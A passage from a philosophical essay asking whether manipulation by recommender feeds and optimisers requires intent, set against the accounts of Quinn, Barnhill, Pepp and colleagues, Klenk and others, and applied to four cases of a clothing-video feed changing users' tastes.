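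In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn answered this by changing what the agent has to intend. In harmful *direct* agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement harms them. He need not intend the harm itself. In harmful *indirect* agency, the victims have no part in the plan, or their part contributes nothing to the harm. The terror bomber's agency is direct because his plan requires him to hit the civilians, even if he would be glad to see them recover. The strategic bomber's is indirect because his plan would work just as well if nobody lived near the factory. Quinn thought direct agency harder to justify because it treats the victims as if they were there for the agent's purposes. He also thought it worse to benefit from people's presence than to harm them in removing an obstacle they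 present.

The planned campaign is direct agency of the profitable kind, but the known feed looks rather similar. Its managers deliberately show people videos to collect their clicks, and watching those videos harms the viewers. A defender could say that the relevant involvement is the change of taste, which only the campaign's team intends. This separates the two cases, but she would need a reason to draw the line there, since the managers also profit from something they do to people while knowing that it harms them.

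The change of taste also helps the managers profit, since clicks are up partly because tastes have changed, whereas the neighbour's lost sleep did not help the trumpeter practise. Frances Kamm distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect from acting because one's act will have that effect. In her example, someone wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun, but she doesn't want to clean up alone. She goes ahead only because she expects her friends to feel indebted and help. Kamm thinks that she still doesn't intend to make them feel indebted. Managers who have read the researchers' report and keep the feed running for the extra clicks are in much the same position.

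The doctrine covers fewer cases than the Kantian argument. It applies only if the change is a harm, so it gives no reason to object if the viewers can afford the clothes and enjoy them. It also doesn't apply to the unnoticed feed, because nobody foresees the change.

### Resentment

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson compared someone who treads on another person's hand by accident, while trying to help her, with someone who does it out of malice. It may hurt just as much in both cases, but she will resent it much more in the second. Strawson took this as evidence that resentment responds to the goodwill, ill will or disregard that other people show, as well as to the injury.

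To conclude from this that intent makes the influence wrong, a defender of the intent view needs three further claims. The first is that the planned campaign shows a bad attitude towards its viewers, which seems fair, since the team hid its involvement to get round their wariness. The second is that nobody behind the unnoticed feed showed a comparable attitude. The third is that when a person has good reason to resent something, someone has wronged that person.

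Both of the added claims are open to question. Strawson's example also included someone treading on a hand out of contemptuous disregard, without any wish to hurt. A company that never asks what its feed does to people might show disregard too, so his argument supports a broader view than the claim that intent is essential. Against the last claim, resentment may be a guide to how much blame someone deserves, while the wrongness of the act depends on other things. T. M. Scanlon holds roughly this view about intent in general.

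On Strawson's account, the recommender itself is not a proper target of resentment. He thought people rightly suspend resentment towards those who can't take part in ordinary adult relationships, such as very young children, and manage or treat them instead. A user furious with a ranking program may have a real grievance, but it would be against the people who run it.

### Planners who adapt

Another argument for the intent view is that a planner who wants a particular change will adapt when people resist, while an accidental process will not. If viewers get tired of cheerful strangers with parcels, the campaign's team can switch to celebrities, or to sad stories about old coats. People have less control over an influence that adapts when they try to avoid it. So even if two viewers end up with the same taste, the one who was watching the campaign had fewer ways to avoid acquiring it.

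Some feeds fit this description of accidental processes quite well. In the two-topic example, a long-horizon system did best by showing the user only parcel videos. Suppose she resists, and each one raises her probability of clicking on the next by 0.015, half as much as before. Thirty parcel videos now bring in 30 × 0.45 + 0.015 × 435, or about 20.0 expected clicks, while thirty mending videos still bring in 20.85. A long-horizon system that accounts for her resistance therefore shows her mending videos, because they get clicks too. A company that only sells new clothes earns nothing from mending, so it has a reason to look for another way to change her mind.

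But the optimiser in the delegated campaign also adapts. When one approach stops producing sales, it switches to others without being told to. It may well adapt faster than a human team that runs the same video all year. So the argument gives a reason to worry about influence that keeps adapting until it gets a fixed result, whether it comes from human intent or from an optimiser with a narrow enough score.

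### Nudges and the subway

Critics of the intent view can reply that everybody influences other people all the time, so doing it on purpose can't be wrong. Philosophers have discussed this reply mainly in relation to *nudges*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone deliberately builds into a decision to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it might as well be fruit. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose it if they hear the survival rate. Recommenders are in the same position, since some video has to come first.

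The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes, to make him late. The rival would have been jostled anyway, but that doesn't excuse Jones.

The example doesn't isolate intent, because the shove also does more damage than ordinary jostling would. Suppose the crowd was about to push the rival out of the same door with the same force, but Jones pushed him first. The rival misses the train either way. Most people would still think he has a complaint against Jones that he would not have had against the crowd. The planned campaign and the unnoticed feed differ in much the same way, and this is probably the clearest intuition in favour of the intent view. It supports only a claim about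 wrongness, since Jones left his rival no worse off than the crowd would have.

The example does not show that all nudging is wrong. A passenger who has to lean somewhere may deliberately lean away from a man with a broken arm. Susser and colleagues define a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. An ordinary nutrition label is not manipulative by this definition, because shoppers understand why it is there and can use it to think. If a user complains that the feed has an order at all, the team can reasonably reply that some video has to come first. That reply does not address the viewers of the planned campaign, who object to the team's reason for choosing that order.

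### Nagging and guilt trips

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, raises a problem for the idea that manipulation is hidden influence. A child who nags his parents for ice cream does so openly, and teenagers who pressure a friend to conform usually do too. Noggle also mentions the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and implied that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a textbook case of manipulation, but its appeal to fear is very open.

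Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that open influence is not manipulation. Suppose a woman who ought not to drink loves martinis, and her friends parade martinis in front of her. If she can't resist, they have coerced her; if she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason but made her own decision. Now suppose she worries about her weight, and other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them. These friends have manipulated her, even though she agrees that she would do better not to drink.

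This is consistent, but it gives up a very common use of the word. Most people would call a guilt trip manipulative, and hardly anyone would call it coercion. Radim Belohrad suggests instead that manipulators hide their real intentions. That fits many cases, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding his intentions either.

Noggle's own solution is to drop the requirement of secrecy. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, he argues that pressure works only if the target acts akratically (against their own better judgment), for instance when a parent gives in to nagging just to stop the noise. On this account, nagging resembles deception because both get people to make mistakes. Probably not all pressure works like this, since a tired parent might sensibly decide that a quiet afternoon is worth an ice cream.

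The objection is to secrecy, not intent, because nagging and guilt trips are usually as deliberate as a secret advertising campaign. But Marcia Baron and Kate Manne describe manipulators who are reckless or unaware of their own motives, and such people are a more serious problem for the intent view than a nagging child.

### The four cases

According to the intent view, the planned campaign manipulates its viewers and wrongs them, whether or not they like their new taste. A good enough purpose, such as finding a hidden bomb, could outweigh that wrong, but selling more clothes does not.

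In the unnoticed feed, nobody manipulates anyone, but the users may still have lost something they cared about. If the company was negligent, like a firm that sells a faulty boiler it never tested, it may owe them a remedy.

The managers of the known feed don't manipulate their users either, but they have to justify the harm they expect to cause. A railway that knowingly crowds its trains until passengers get hurt isn't excused because it never pushed anyone. If the managers learn from the report that changing users' tastes is profitable, and start choosing videos for that purpose, they are running a planned campaign.

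The delegated campaign is the most awkward case for this view. Nobody at the company intends to change what people want, so nobody has manipulated the viewers under the definitions that require intent. The Kantian argument doesn't apply either, because it requires a plan that includes changing the viewers' tastes, and suspecting that the optimiser changes tastes isn't the same as intending it to. Quinn's test does count against the company, because the company involves viewers for its own profit and that involvement harms them. The argument about influence that adapts also counts against it. But someone who relies only on the definitions and the Kantian argument would have to accept that a company can avoid the charge of manipulation by giving the job to an optimiser and taking care not to find out how it works.

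## The view that only the influence matters

People who hold that only the influence matters start from the position of the person influenced. Suppose a woman who has used one of the four video apps finds in December that she has spent her savings on clothes and no longer mends her old ones. Her losses are the same whoever or whatever chose the videos. On this view, her complaint depends only on what the videos did to her and how they did it.

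The best argument for this view is that a manipulator's secret plan is objectionable only if there is something wrong with the thing planned. Nobody minds a secret plan to bake a birthday cake, for example. So anyone who condemns the planned campaign has to explain what is bad about acquiring a taste in that way, and the explanation will probably apply to the users of the unnoticed feed too. Similarly, poisoning someone on purpose is worse than poisoning her through a leaking pipe, but the poison is bad for her either way, and a doctor can diagnose it without asking who was responsible.

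A defender of the intent view can answer that manipulation is more like lying, which nobody does by accident. Someone who gives a stranger wrong directions by mistake has misinformed him, but she hasn't lied to him. If manipulation resembles lying in this way, the unnoticed feed may have harmed its users, but it did not manipulate them, whereas the campaign did manipulate its viewers.

### Definitions without a manipulator

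Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, defines manipulation by what it does, as one might define poison. A person is manipulated when something directly influences her beliefs, desires or feelings so that they fall short of the ideals for such states in a way that usually goes against her own interests, or probably does in the circumstances. Barnhill's earlier definition, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, included the word "intentionally" and measured the shortfall by the manipulator's own ideals, but the 2014 version does neither.

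Two cases in the earlier paper suggest why intent may matter less than it seems to. A woman selling her house bakes cookies before a viewing because she knows the smell will make buyers keener. A baker puts fresh cookies in an open window because he knows the smell will bring in passers-by. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation. The smell is a poor reason to buy a house but an acceptable reason to buy a cookie. Both sellers intend the effect, so intent can't explain the difference.

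Barnhill arrived at the rest of her definition in the same way. A father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy so that she will agree to cancel a trip has drugged rather than manipulated her, so the influence has to be direct. An adviser who tells a president that a war would help him win re-election encourages him to be far too self-interested, but this still looks like advice. Barnhill therefore requires that the person fall short in a way that typically goes against their own interests.

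The parcel videos may or may not count as manipulation under Barnhill's definition. A stranger's delight is some evidence that a new coat is fun to unwrap, much as a smell is evidence about a cookie, but it is poor evidence that a viewer will be glad to have bought thirty coats. If the viewer's new taste conflicts with what she thinks she has reason to do, and costs her money she needed, the definition probably counts it as the result of manipulation, and it gives the same answer in all four cases.

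Allen Wood, also writing in 2014, allows for manipulation without a manipulator. This fits his view that words like "coercion" and "manipulation" are most useful when they refer to objective facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, it would require a wrongdoer. But poverty can leave a man no acceptable alternative to a dangerous job even though nobody has threatened him, and a market full of advertisements might similarly distort how people choose even though no single advertiser planned the result.

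*Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, a 2022 chapter by Michael Klenk, separates manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour. It holds that manipulated behaviour is explained by an injustice, which need not involve anyone's intentions, so a tool without a mind can manipulate people. Applying this account to the unnoticed feed requires identifying an injustice, and a change of taste is not obviously one in itself.

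Other philosophers look for the harm in what feeds do to people's reasons or values. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) argues that social media algorithms often make users act for things that are not reasons at all, and invite them to act on reasons cut off from their wider commitments. It concludes that the platforms create wrongful risks to users' autonomy. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* looks for the harm in value collapse, roughly a narrowing of what people care about. It rejects the popular claim that automated influence is harmful because users have little or no control over it, partly because of evidence about how well targeted advertising works.

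### Propaganda that nobody plans

Jacques Ellul treated propaganda similarly in 1962. He distinguished political propaganda, in which a government, party or pressure group pursues chosen goals by calculated methods, from sociological propaganda, in which a society spreads its own way of life. Film-makers, advertisers and teachers express that way of life in their work, often without realising it, and their audiences come to judge good and bad by it. Ellul thought that sociological propaganda rarely produces action directly but prepares people for propaganda that does.

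The unnoticed feed fits this description well. The strangers with parcels are showing how they live, and the recommender shows their videos to more people. By December the users regard frequent buying as normal, and a clothing company that then starts ordinary advertising will find them easy to persuade. But Ellul's category includes most of the ways any culture is passed on. A society that prized mending would also produce sociological propaganda, so the label alone doesn't give anyone grounds for complaint.

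In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley argues that propaganda can be sincere, since someone who has absorbed a flawed ideology can spread it while believing every word. One of his main categories of propaganda is a contribution to public debate that appeals to an ideal while tending to erode it, such as talk of freedom that makes people less free. A contribution belongs in this category because of that tendency, even if the speaker is unaware of it.

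Stanley is writing about political speech, so applying this to a video app is a stretch. But a feed labeled "for you" is a parallel case. The label appeals to the ideal of serving each user's own tastes, and the feed may gradually replace those tastes.

### Mud on the path

An account of manipulation that leaves out the manipulator has to explain why not everything that affects people badly manipulates them. In *Manipulative Machines*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson (2022) give the example of a superstitious walker who is frightened by a streak of mud. Her fear is groundless and does her no good. If manipulation is only influence that makes people fall short of ideals, the mud has manipulated her, which is absurd.

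Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a shorter statement of the same argument, uses a person instead of the mud. Daniel is three months sober and has left a relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

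Pepp and colleagues repair the definition by adding a condition. A behaviour counts as manipulation only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency helps explain why the behaviour occurs. The mud and the stranger's face don't meet this definition, because frightening walkers doesn't explain why the mud is there, and the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the face looks as it does.

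They contrast this with an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, judging interest by watch time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views extremist videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, and others are horrified but can't look away. The engineer did not expect this, but the algorithm shows these videos partly because they keep viewers watching longer than the viewers would have rationally chosen to, so by the revised definition it manipulates them.

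### Purpose without a mind

This condition is easier to apply to the unnoticed feed if we separate two effects of a parcel video: it gets a click now, and it changes what the user will want later. A feed trained on clicks shows the video because of the first effect. The second may also help explain why the user sees it, depending on the history.

In the two-topic example, the myopic system strengthened the user's taste for mending, but it would have kept showing her mending videos even if her taste had never changed, so the change doesn't explain what she saw. In the run that began with a glitch, however, she saw parcel videos from the fifth round on *because* the four accidental ones had changed her taste. If her taste had stayed fixed, the system would have gone back to mending videos.

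So if the change in taste bypasses her reason, the same simple program manipulates her taste in one run but not the other. But by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, it exploits user tampering in neither run, because it would recommend whatever was most likely to get a click even if it had been trained in a world where tastes never changed.

Product testing can meet the condition too. The version that showed parcels won the 30-round A/B test, but if people's tastes had stayed fixed, it would have lost, with 13.5 expected clicks against 16.5. Everyone now sees parcel videos because those videos change people's tastes, though nobody at the company has thought about this effect.

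This does reintroduce purpose, but only in a thin sense that requires no mind. Some orchids look like female wasps because the resemblance attracts males, which carry the pollen. Many philosophers of biology think that saying the resemblance is *for* attracting wasps just means that it exists because it attracts them. A feed's parcel videos can be for changing tastes in the same sense.

But with this repair, manipulation no longer depends only on the influence. Two users could see the same videos in the same order, one from a feed that kept the parcel videos because they changed people, and the other from a random shuffle that happened to produce the same list. Both users end up with the same taste and empty savings accounts, but only the first feed counts as manipulative. Someone who objected to the intent view because it treats identical users differently should find this uncomfortable.

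How an influence came about does matter for prevention. A random shuffle will probably show something else tomorrow, while a feed that keeps whatever works is likely to go on changing people until someone stops it. The company therefore has a good reason to fix the feed and ignore the shuffle. But a user changed by the feed has lost no more than a user changed in the same way by the shuffle.

The condition may also still count too many influences as manipulation. A newborn's cry presumably evolved because it gets parents out of bed before they have thought about it. If this bypasses their reason, the condition implies that newborns manipulate their parents. Some people will happily accept that, but most wouldn't say it seriously.

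### Whether to change the word

Pepp and colleagues consider three ways of talking about machines. On the *conservative* view, existing influence-based theories need only a slight adjustment to cover them. On the *dismissive* view, it hardly matters whether machines literally manipulate anyone, as long as people can talk as if they did to make sense of dealing with them. A chess player talks this way when she says that the computer wants her queen. On the *ameliorative* view, people should change the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of what machines do. Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour the ameliorative view.

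Their case for it is that people use the concept of manipulation to work out who is responsible and to prevent some of it. If manipulation requires someone who intends it, people will look for an engineer with bad intentions, and in the Instagram example there isn't one. If the algorithm itself can be the manipulator, they will look instead to the company, which ought to take precautions before releasing it, as firms do with other hazardous products.

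Redefining the word is sensible as policy, but it can't show that what the word newly covers is wrong. Someone who thinks the unnoticed feed is harmless will see only a new label, and may suspect that the label carries over the blame people attach to human schemers.

Sophie Gibert (2023) would say that this argument is about the wrong thing. On her *reductive view*, manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. The users of the unnoticed feed would then not need to settle how to define manipulation, but they would need to name the right that the feed infringed. There should also be independent reason to believe in that right, and it is not obvious that people have a right to keep their earlier tastes.

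### What a manager may do

The moral philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon give a more general argument for setting intent aside. Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. The doctrine of double effect holds that harm as a means is harder to justify than harm as a side effect, so the answer seems to depend on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. Thomson thought it absurd to tell the pilot to examine his own intentions, because he needs to know how much the factory matters to the war and how many children will die.

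A product manager who asks whether she may leave a feed running is in a similar position. She needs to know what the feed is doing to its users and what they would gain or lose if she changed it, and she won't learn much by examining her own motives.

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon explains why people nevertheless think intent matters so much. He distinguishes whether an act is *permissible* from what it *means*, which depends on the agent's reasons and what they show about the agent's attitude to others. Jones, who pushed his rival out of the subway car just before the crowd would have, had no adequate justification for pushing anyone, whatever his motive. His motive shows how little he cared about his rival, which explains why the rival resents him and not the crowd. So Scanlon can accept the intuition about Jones without concluding that intent made the push wrong.

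Scanlon allows exceptions. Someone who asks a friend for advice is entitled to assume that the friend is trying to help, so a friend with a hidden aim may do wrong even if the advice is reasonable. Similarly, if an app leads its users to believe that its feed is meant to benefit them, the company's real aim may affect whether its recommendations are permissible.

A defender of double effect can reply that the pilot is deciding much more than his question covers. People choose plans, and a plan includes what they would do if things changed. If the hospital moved to another town, a pilot targeting the children would follow it, and one targeting the factory would not. An adviser can sensibly tell the pilot that he may carry out one plan but not the other. Another common example is a landlord who turns away a tenant because of her race. His motive seems to make the refusal wrong even if he also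 had a good reason to refuse her that he didn't act on.

The point about plans is a good one, and it applies to the campaign's team, who will choose next month's videos by whether they change tastes. It is weaker for the videos people have already watched, because two plans that would diverge later can have the same effects up to December, and the users would be complaining about those effects.

### Power, used or unused

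The argument so far has been about what a feed does to one user at a time. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think this is too narrow. They define *automated influence* as using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them in ways meant to shape their behaviour. The unnoticed feed qualifies because its owner means to get clicks, whatever happens to users' tastes.

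They distinguish *interactional* criticism, which concerns wrongs done directly to individuals, from *structural* criticism, which concerns the social arrangements that result from many interactions, whether or not anyone intended them. Some effects are small for each person but large in total. If a hundred thousand people give up mending, the repair shops may close, and a man who has never opened the app can no longer get his coat relined, even though he has no complaint against any particular video.

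The structural approach also weakens the reply that users agreed to this. Benn and Lazar point out that a company may need data from only about a fifth of its users to train a model that makes reliable predictions about the rest. Once enough people share their data, anyone who refuses gains almost no protection, and her only real alternative is to stop using the service. If the same is true across the internet, which many people depend on for their work and friendships, clicking "I agree" does little to justify what follows.

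Benn and Lazar conclude that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy, because a few companies have great power over everyone else without an adequate right to it. Lazar (2024) opens a later study of such power by quoting the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that a tool can become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not".

Hamilton (2025) makes a similar complaint in *Digital Domination*, drawing on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. On this view, a slave whose kindly master always leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. According to Philip Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in some of her choices, at will and with impunity.

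Hamilton describes a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring. He uses a private browser window so that ring advertisements don't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. No advertisement has interfered with him, but he has already changed his behaviour to suit a system he can't control.

Republicans do give intent some weight. Pettit counts interference as unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, so a passenger who happens to take another traveller's favourite seat on the metro does that traveller no injustice. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms cannot dominate people because they have no will, and that government by algorithm might even reduce domination. They add that a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans must still be answerable to citizens, or the algorithm may just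 transmit the will of its makers.

So the unnoticed change of taste is not itself an act of domination. But Pettit's definition concerns what someone *can* do. In their discussion of surveillance, Benn and Lazar say roughly that people can do something if they would probably succeed by trying. By that standard, the feed's owner already has the power to change his users' tastes, since his feed has done it without his trying. He could do it on purpose next year, for a clothing company or a political party. The republican complaint still involves intent, but only intentions that somebody could form.

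How serious the complaint is depends on what limits the owner's power, such as laws that apply to him or rival apps his users could easily switch to. The complaint also applies equally to a powerful feed that has never changed anyone's taste. The argument from power therefore gives good support to the claim that a feed can be objectionable whatever its aim, but not to the claim that *only* the influence matters.

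### Verdicts on the four cases

By Barnhill's definition, either all four cases involve manipulation or none does, depending on whether the new taste falls short of an ideal in a way that is bad for the people who have it.

The condition Pepp and colleagues add can separate the cases. Suppose that the videos do bypass people's reason. The planned campaign is then manipulative, because the team chose the videos for their effect on taste. The delegated campaign is manipulative too, because the optimiser kept the combinations that changed people's taste and so led to purchases. The company can't avoid this verdict by taking care not to ask how the program works, which is a clear advantage over the intent view.

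The known feed probably also qualifies, since the managers left it running because clicks were up, and clicks were up partly because tastes had changed. For the unnoticed feed, the answer depends on whether the parcel videos would have kept their place if tastes had not changed. The company might be able to find out by experiment, even though it had no intention either way.

The viewers of the planned campaign have an extra reason to object to the influence, and it doesn't depend on the team's intentions. They falsely believe that the cheerful strangers are showing off their clothes unprompted, which would be true in a feed full of unpaid enthusiasts.

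But suppose the team labelled every video as a paid advertisement and the viewers' tastes changed just as much. Someone who thinks only the influence matters would have to say that the campaign wronged its viewers no more than the unnoticed feed wronged its users. Many people would still feel the campaign was worse. A follower of Scanlon can explain this feeling by granting that the team deserves more blame.

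## The view that indifference is enough

A person can manipulate someone without wanting to lead her astray. In 2014 the philosopher Marcia Baron argued that a manipulator need only want someone to act in a certain way and be reckless about how he gets her to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron added that manipulators need not be aware of having this aim. A salesman who says whatever will close the deal fits her description, even if much of what he says happens to be true.

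In the same year, Kate Manne gave the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The gifts make her relatives feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but Manne thinks she is manipulating them all the same.

Someone who thinks that manipulation requires conscious intent can deny this. But even if Manne is right, Joan's case is of limited help with automated systems. The natural explanation of her gifts is that she wants her relatives to feel guilty but won't admit it to herself, so her intention is hidden rather than absent. The owner of the unnoticed feed has no hidden wish to change anyone's taste in clothes. Baron's description is more useful here, because her manipulator may have an ordinary aim, such as making a sale, and lack only a proper concern for how he achieves it.

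### Klenk's definition

Michael Klenk makes that missing concern the core of his definition. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, holds that someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions are met:

1. He aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown her no reason at all.

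The second condition concerns the method rather than the result. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level may know that the pupils have good reason to eat it, but he still meets the condition, because the position of the fruit isn't meant to show them that reason. By contrast, Klenk says in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a marketer can put up a poster explaining the real benefits of a new medicine without manipulating anyone, even if she doesn't care about its readers' goals. A picture or a show of emotion can also reveal reasons, without any argument, if it makes people more likely to recognise their reasons and act on them.

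These versions describe what a person intends or disregards. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, extends the account to systems by replacing the person's aim with a function. For example, some websites make it very hard to cancel a subscription. The design is there because it keeps subscribers from leaving, which can be true even if no individual designer intended it. On this version, an influence is manipulative if it has a goal and the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain why it uses the means it does.

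Klenk's main example is YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. As he describes it, the system optimises for a specific goal and is largely unconstrained in how it reaches it. If it offers someone an extremist video, it does so because the video serves that goal, regardless of whether the video reveals any reason to watch it. This is a simplified picture of YouTube, and a system that also took account of what viewers thought of a video afterwards would be harder to classify.

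Klenk used to call this lack of concern "carelessness", but he dropped the word because it suggested laziness. Iago, who tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, plans every step carefully and is indifferent only to whether Othello sees real reasons for believing it. A doctor who tries to explain a treatment and muddles it is careless in the everyday sense, but she isn't manipulating her patient. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A bullshitter differs from a liar, who means to pass on something false, because he doesn't care whether what he says is true.

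### What schemers and optimisers have in common

The best reason to accept this view is that most deliberate manipulators are indifferent too. As Klenk points out, few fraudsters mislead people for the sake of misleading them. They want money, and many would send an honest letter if it brought in as much. The team behind the planned campaign would probably show viewers tests of how long its coats last if that sold more clothes than showing cheerful strangers. Like the optimiser in the delegated campaign, the team chooses whatever works.

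Klenk adapts a case from Moti Gorin that separates this view from its rivals. A politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that voters do, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Her arguments lead the voters to reasonable beliefs, so it is hard to fault her influence, and she isn't trying to get them to make a mistake about the environment. Klenk still thinks she manipulates them, because she would have switched to empty slogans if those had won more votes. Some readers will think she is only a hypocrite who argued well, so the case can't settle the matter alone.

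Even so, voters have some reason to mind her indifference. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". People can't count on someone like that to keep giving them good reasons, even if she gives them good ones now.

### Advertisers, composers and hosts

An obvious objection is that far too much counts as manipulation on this view. Klenk's examples of manipulation in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* include a detergent advertisement that isn't meant to give customers evidence, and a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. He also accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulation. His definition seems to cover a film composer who adds violins because they make audiences cry, and a host who asks about a guest's holiday because the question puts people at ease.

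In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) uses a similar objection to reject the view that manipulation is everything between rational persuasion and coercion, because that could include dressing up for a job interview. But an applicant usually wears a suit because suits impress interviewers, and would wear it even if it revealed no reason to hire him. This indifference to revealing reasons seems to make him a manipulator on Klenk's definition too. Klenk also warns that too wide a definition burdens designers with too many requirements.

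He answers the charge that his account is too broad by saying that calling something manipulation doesn't condemn it. Manipulation may be slightly worse than honest persuasion that would have worked equally well. Any more serious fault depends on whether the situation calls for persuasion. Parents need not explain everything to a small child, but they should explain more as the child grows up. The composer is likewise excused, because people go to the cinema expecting a film to play on their feelings.

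This reply is reasonable, but it means that indifference is enough for manipulation but not for serious wrongdoing. A critic of the unnoticed feed would still have to show that its users are entitled to expect reasons. That is hard to believe about a feed of comic videos, though easier if the feed selects health advice or its owner tells users that it picks what is good for them.

### Can a machine fail to care?

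Another objection is that indifference is a fault only in someone who ought to care. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that manipulators violate a norm of care that applies when people deal with each other. That norm doesn't bind a ranking program, so the program can't violate it.

An argument in Klenk's early work points the other way. A program may learn that users aged 25 to 30 are often interested in travel and like new experiences, but Klenk doubted that learning such correlations amounts to grasping anyone's reasons. A program that can't grasp reasons can't aim to reveal them, so he suspected that software of this kind necessarily manipulates people. This argument seems to prove too much, because a smoke alarm can't grasp reasons either, and the argument would imply that it manipulates people when it gets them to leave a building.

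The later version, which refers to functions, handles the alarm better. Engineers designed the alarm to sound when there is smoke, so that people would know they had a reason to leave. The purpose of revealing a reason explains the noise, even though the alarm has no mind. When a feed ranks videos only by expected clicks, no such purpose explains the ranking. The test resembles Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition, but a feed can fail Klenk's test even if its videos don't bypass anyone's reason.

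On this reading, however, calling a program "indifferent" is close to a metaphor. Mills objected to people who use others' reasons as tools to influence them, and it is not clear that a program has any attitude towards its users that the users could object to.

The other option is to attribute the indifference to the designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an algorithm might count as manipulative because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from manipulating users. Designers are people, so the norm of care clearly applies to them. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. One designer might have checked whether such messages help users understand their diet, while another might have checked only whether users order fewer burgers. Only the second designer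 is indifferent, even though both could release the same assistant.

This version gives users somebody to criticise, but it has two problems. Identical programs can get different verdicts because their makers' habits differ. It is also circular as it stands, since designers can't take care to avoid manipulative influence until they know which influences are manipulative. A defender could repair it by asking whether the designer took care that the program's methods would reveal reasons to users, but would still have to say what counts as revealing a reason.

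### Measuring what nobody has defined

Klenk admits that his criterion needs a clearer account of revealing reasons and a way to test for it. A parcel video might show a viewer that new clothes are fun, which is a reason of sorts to buy them, but not whether she can afford them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's reasons depend on her own considered desires or on something outside them, but on either view, nobody can infer those reasons from her clicks alone.

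Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. A simpler test is to ask whether they would have used the same method even if it revealed none. Klenk applies this test to reminders from the meditation app Headspace in *(Online) Manipulation*, but the manuscript counts the reminders as manipulative if the designers would *not* have used them without their power to reveal reasons, which contradicts his own definition. One of the formal conditions in *Interpersonal Manipulation* is also wrong, because it counts anyone whose method fails to reveal reasons as a manipulator, including a doctor who tried to explain and failed.

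These mistakes can be fixed, and the test is easier to apply in simple cases than the objection suggests. Suppose a recommender estimates that a user will click on a parcel video with probability 0.12 and on a review of coat durability with probability 0.10. It shows the parcel video, but it would show the review if the review's probability were 0.13. Whether either video gives the user a reason to buy or not to buy doesn't affect which one it shows, and an auditor could learn this from the scoring rule without deciding what a reason is.

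Klenk's definition is harder to apply to mixed systems. Suppose the company adds a bonus for videos that its staff rate as informative. A bonus of 0.05 raises the review's score to 0.15 and puts it first. A bonus of 0.01 raises it only to 0.11, so the parcel video still ranks first, although the same bonus would change the order if the scores were closer. Klenk treats manipulation as a yes-or-no matter, but concern for reasons comes in degrees, and his definition sets no threshold.

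### Back to the clothes

On this view, the planned campaign is manipulative, and labelling every video as an advertisement would not change that. The team would still be choosing videos for their effect on viewers, without caring whether the videos gave anyone a reason to buy.

The unnoticed feed also manipulates its users, but perhaps not into liking new clothes. Klenk defines manipulation by the effect an influence is for, and the feed is for getting clicks. The change in taste is a by-product unless it helps explain which videos the feed shows. Similarly, someone who nags a friend into going to parties, where the friend takes up smoking, has manipulated her into going to parties but not into smoking. Baron's account may not cover the feed's owner. If "recklessness" has its usual legal meaning, the owner is reckless only if he is aware of a risk, and he may never have suspected anything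 wrong with how the feed gets its clicks.

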